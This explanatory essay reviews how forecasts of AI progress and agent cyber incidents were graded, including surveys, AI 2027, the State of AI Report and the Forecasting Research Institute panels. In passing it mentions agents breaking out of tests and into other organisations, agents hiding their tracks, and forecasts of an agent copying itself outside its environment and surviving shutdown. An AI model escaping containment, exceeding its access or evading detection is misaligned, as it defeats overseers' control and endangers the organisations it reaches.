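Political psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* catalogues the excuses that experts made after failed forecasts. Some said that the event had almost happened, or that it would still happen later. Others said that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that they had erred in the less harmful direction. Experts who had predicted the break-up of Canada, for example, could say that it had almost happened, because Quebec voted to stay by about one percentage point in the 1995 referendum.

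An excuse like that can be true, but experts used these defences mostly when they were wrong. A forecaster who was right seldom admits to being almost wrong. The fair rule is to apply the defence to everyone or to no one. If a blocked break-in counts in favour of someone who said 80%, it should also count against someone who said 20%. It is simpler to write a separate statement about near misses before the period begins, and then score the original statement exactly as worded.

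Timing should be treated the same way. If a forecaster predicts that a new law will pass by January 2028 and it passes in March 2028, the prediction is false. A second prediction with a deadline a year later would show whether the forecaster was wrong about the law or only about the date.

### Forecasts that prevent the event

A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a security agency warns that agents under test will probably break into another company through an open connection. Labs close their connections, and no break-in follows. If "probably" is scored as 80%, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, even though the warning may have prevented a break-in.

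The agency could avoid this by making two conditional forecasts, such as 80% if fewer than half of the major labs cut their test machines off from the internet by June, and 25% if half or more do. The judge scores only the forecast whose condition came true. If most labs act and nothing happens, the agency's 25% forecast scores 0.06. But the other forecast goes unscored, so the agency needs even more questions to show any skill.

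Conditional forecasts don't show whether the action caused the result. Labs might cut their connections because they had already had a serious scare, and a lab with that history might have more incidents than others whatever it did. It would be better to compare similar labs that did and didn't act, or to count how often agents try to reach the outside. If agents keep trying and fail at the closed connection, the warning probably prevented some incidents. If they stop trying, the cause may be a change in the models.

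A forecaster can also excuse any false alarm by claiming that people heeded the warning and averted the disaster. A forecaster who wants to use that defence should state in advance which action would lower the probability, by how much, and what evidence would show that someone had taken it. Without that record, the judge should count the forecast as a miss.

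## What checks of earlier AI and cyber forecasts found

Nobody seems to have published a test comparing a calculated rate of agent cyber incidents with a forecast based on historical cases. The closest evidence comes from later checks, mostly by the forecasters themselves, of forecasts about AI's hacking ability, the first attacks by agents, or the reactions of companies and governments.

### A survey about 2025

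AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked 421 people how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers.

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Actual |
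|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

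Of the four tests, Cybench is the closest to agent incidents, and its forecasts were the furthest off. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen written explanations and suggested two causes. Some respondents expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought labs would avoid publishing high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. The second mistake is about what labs disclose rather than what their models can do, and a forecast of publicly known incidents can go wrong in the same way.

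Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within only 70% of the 130 valid ranges for Cybench and 58% of the 111 for revenue. This looks like overconfidence, but everyone was forecasting the same two numbers, so one surprising year could make many respondents look overconfident at once.

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would go from low to medium, and it did. The level for autonomy also rose, as did the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The median forecasts for those were 65% and 30%. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so that question could not be resolved. Forecasters were predicting how OpenAI would rate its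 models, not how often people would misuse them.

Overall, the respondents predicted test scores more accurately than real-world effects. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because they had a smaller amount of good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. Forecasters of agent incidents have even less data to work with.

### Dates that already look late

In GovAI's worm survey, the median expert expected AI help with the hardest exploits to be widespread by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. Both dates looked too late by the time Halstead and Righetti published them. When the respondents answered, the best models were good at finding software flaws but weak at turning them into working exploits, a weakness that Anthropic's Mythos overcame in 2026.

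The forecasts haven't strictly failed yet. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a model as strong as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet their definition. But the definition depends on the result of a study with moderately skilled hackers, so someone would have to run one to settle the question. A median date also leaves half of the probability for earlier years. An expert who answered "2031" might have given 2026 a 10% chance or a 1% chance, and those two forecasts should get very different scores.

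Most forecasts of AI's abilities in this period were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

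The outcomes fell within Todd's ranges for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He had often placed his early forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster trend since. Extending the faster trend would have been more accurate.

However, Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Real-world effects can lag behind ability, so past underestimates of ability don't by themselves justify raising every incident forecast.

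### A miss that became a "partial"

The investor Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report predicted that an AI attack would lead to emergency diplomacy, and the prediction was due to be judged in October 2026. The report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* counted the prediction as correct only if a specific attack led to an urgent session of the UN Security Council or urgent NATO consultations.

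*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) graded the prediction on 8 October. The scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* marks it "Partial" because AI risks reached the Security Council on 23 September, although the graders had not established that an attack triggered an emergency debate. Without that evidence, the prediction counts as a miss under the rule they had published beforehand.

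The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and defines a "partial" as one that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. Here the failed condition was the main point of the prediction. Five of the ten predictions from 2025 received a partial, compared with eight of the 59 from earlier years. The 2025 set scores 45% if partials earn half credit and 20% if they earn none.

To their credit, the forecasters give a reason for every verdict on their predictions, never edit the original wording and advise readers to be suspicious of predictions marked partly correct. They attribute their misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to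 American export controls.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from its first useful agents to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two people who co-wrote the scenario, checks the part about 2025. It estimates that progress on the quantitative predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages over categories, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

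The AI Futures Project graded the prose of its scenario one passage at a time, without a fixed rule for verdicts such as "broadly accurate". It gave that verdict to a passage describing agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. Another passage claims that training a model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. The group judged that AI had become very strong at helping human hackers, but that its ability to hack alone was unclear. It also admitted that one long passage had been an easy prediction, because it was already true when the scenario was published.

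An independent tracker covers 53 of the AI 2027 scenario's predictions. Its maintainer uses AI agents to collect evidence and approves each change of status by hand. According to *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, 27 predictions were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track in spring 2026, and four were behind. The other 22 were only beginning to show signs of coming true or were too early to test. The success rate is therefore 51% across all 53 predictions, or 87% across the 31 with a clearer status.

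The tracker's maintainer found that most predicted advances in ability were happening later than forecast, while several security developments had come early. The main example is Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own. The tracker matches this with a passage about a model in early 2027, which makes the event about a year early. But FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches it with the passage about coding agents becoming good hackers, in the section on late 2025, which makes it a few months late. Both matches are reasonable, which makes it hard to grade a story after the events. A list of dated claims, drawn up on the day of publication, would have prevented this problem.

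Staff at the forecasting company FutureSearch had studied the scenario's models in 2025 and expected slower progress than it described. The company's review acknowledges that nobody can measure how many details of a story were right, but its author found the resemblance to real events close enough to move a forecast for superhuman AI programmers from 2032 to 2031.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. This isn't fully comparable with the earlier 65%, because the graders had removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which the scenario had done badly. They called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

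The same review also checks the scenario's claim that the leading lab would by then be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The scenario was too optimistic on this point. The graders doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level of security, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents.

### Reviews by two critics and a security company

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In a September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they reviewed their own claims in light of the summer's incidents. They wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents, and had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly models could improve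 at hacking.

These admissions are useful because they are specific enough to change a forecast. Someone who assumed basic precautions in early 2026 would have thought a break-in like the one at Hugging Face very unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", since people learned about the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That is a fair reading of the known cases, but they are a weak test because agents that hide their tracks well are less likely to be among them. Even Anthropic's break-in of January 2026 went unnoticed for months. A stronger test would be to check, after a serious accident, whether smaller ones of the same kind had come first and whether anyone had noticed them in time.

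In its *2026 Threatscape report* (2026), the security company HarfangLab graded its seven predictions for 2025, marking four as fulfilled, two as partly fulfilled and one as not fulfilled. One of the four was that attackers would probably use agentic AI. As evidence, the company cites the espionage campaign that used Claude and malware that uses a language model to rewrite its own code. The prediction did not specify how many such attacks there would be or how much the agents would do alone, so a single case was enough to fulfil it. HarfangLab was stricter about its prediction that attackers would use malware planted in 2024 for disruption in 2025, which it marked as not fulfilled even though it thought some cases might have gone undetected.

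### Would a simple rule have done as well?

The table compares some of these forecasts with rules that need no knowledge of AI.

| Forecast | How it did | Simple rule | How the rule did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, four test scores | Average miss of 10 points | Halve the failure rate on every test | Average miss of 13 points |
| AI Digest survey, three OpenAI risk levels | Brier score of 0.258 | Say 50% every time | Brier score of 0.250 |
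| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | Miss of 10.5 points | No change | Miss of 2.5 points |
| *AI 2027*, OpenAI's revenue in late 2025 | About 10% too low | No change since late 2024 | About 70% too low |
| State of AI Report, ten predictions from 2025 | 2 fully right | None will happen | 8 right |
| HarfangLab, agents in attacks | Right | Attackers try every popular new tool | Right |

The halving rule has an unfair advantage because nobody proposed it before the results were known, but it came closer than the survey's median on every test except FrontierMath. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30 points on average, so the respondents did know something about the speed of progress. On OpenAI's risk levels, they did about as well as a coin toss, though three questions about one company are very little evidence.

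The State of AI Report rightly notes that predictions of nothing unusual would score well, but readers would learn nothing from them. It, instead, predicts events that are unlikely to happen, so a few correct predictions can be impressive. But it doesn't publish probabilities, so readers can't tell whether it gave the emergency debate a 20% or a 70% chance.

The continuity hypothesis has a simple rival too. Someone who had merely said "no AI disaster this year" would also have been right.

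### Did numbers or words do better?

These checks don't show whether numerical or qualitative forecasts are more accurate, because the two kinds mostly covered different subjects. The best numerical forecasts were about test scores, which organisations publish often and which usually rise. Most of the qualitative forecasts were about attacks, policy or the behaviour of companies, which are harder to predict in any form. The survey's numerical forecasts were also less accurate on revenue and public opinion.

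Numerical forecasts made errors easier to measure. The 62% forecast was 20 points below the actual Cybench score, whereas two careful readers of *AI 2027* disagree about whether its hacking prediction was early or late. Verbal predictions were sometimes more informative, though. *AI 2027* predicted that hacking skill would appear as a side effect of training models to code, and Anthropic's testers later gave much the same explanation for what Mythos could do. A security agency that believed this prediction would have known to expect better hacking from every strong coding model, which it could not have learned from a Cybench forecast alone.

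Neither kind of forecast gave much warning of the main events of summer 2026. The AI Digest survey had no question about agents breaking out of tests, and none of HarfangLab's nine headline predictions for 2026 covered this. *AI 2027* came closest, with a passage set in January 2027 where a safety team finds that a model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The forecasters' biggest failure here was their choice of what to forecast, which better probabilities would not have fixed.

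A fair comparison would have to apply both methods on the same day to the same questions, such as whether an agent will break into another outside organisation by a given date.

### Forecasts that are still open

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, just before the summer's disclosures, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. The panel most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

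Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it ever happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 16 to 18% that it happens by that year. If no such event occurs by then, that would fit the panel's view well and do little to show whether the panel or a sceptic was right.

Cybercrime losses will provide an earlier test. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses for 2025, about double the $10.3 billion for 2022. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Continuing the growth rate since 2022 would give about $27 billion in 2026 and $87 billion in 2031. The median expert expects only $70 billion in 2031 even with rapid progress, so the extrapolation and the expert forecasts will eventually be easy to tell apart. But nobody can be certain until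 2030 whether the slow or rapid forecast applies. The respondents also expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to cause much of the increase, so total losses will be a poor measure of break-ins by agents.

The panel also forecast whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because both models were already public. This was stricter grading than the State of AI Report applied when it marked a prediction "partial".

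Two of the State of AI Report's nine open predictions for 2027 describe events that could count as agent cyber incidents. The first is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a leading lab's closed model. The second is that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep running after the original is shut down. Both are specific, but no one can grade the first until the report defines "AI-led".

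The Forecasting Research Institute also has AI models forecasting such risks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) on 11 September. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research and gives a probability with a short explanation. The forecasts cover cyber risk and update every week, but a year of forecasts of one event is only one test because they are all checked against the same outcome. Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%.

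### What parity with human forecasters means

A newer result supports the earlier findings that AI systems forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI.

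Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Even so, an AI forecast is probably about as good as an expert's, and much cheaper, for a question such as whether the EU will open an investigation by March.

Parity implies much less about rare events, because errors on them barely change an average score. Suppose five of a test's 500 questions are about events with a true chance of 1%. An AI that forecasts 0.1% for each will on average worsen its overall Brier score by less than one millionth, but an insurer who used that forecast would charge a tenth of the right premium.

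AI forecasters may also lose their main advantage on rare events. Telling the Future attributes much of their success to speed, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. No agent has caused a billion-dollar accident, so there is no past frequency to use in forecasting one.

Forecasters have trouble predicting progress in AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts reply that 5% events do happen. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from a historical rate and adjusts it slightly, works badly for AI. If they are right, AI forecasters could underestimate agent incidents for the same reason, and averaging several models, as AIRO does, would not correct an error shared by all of them.
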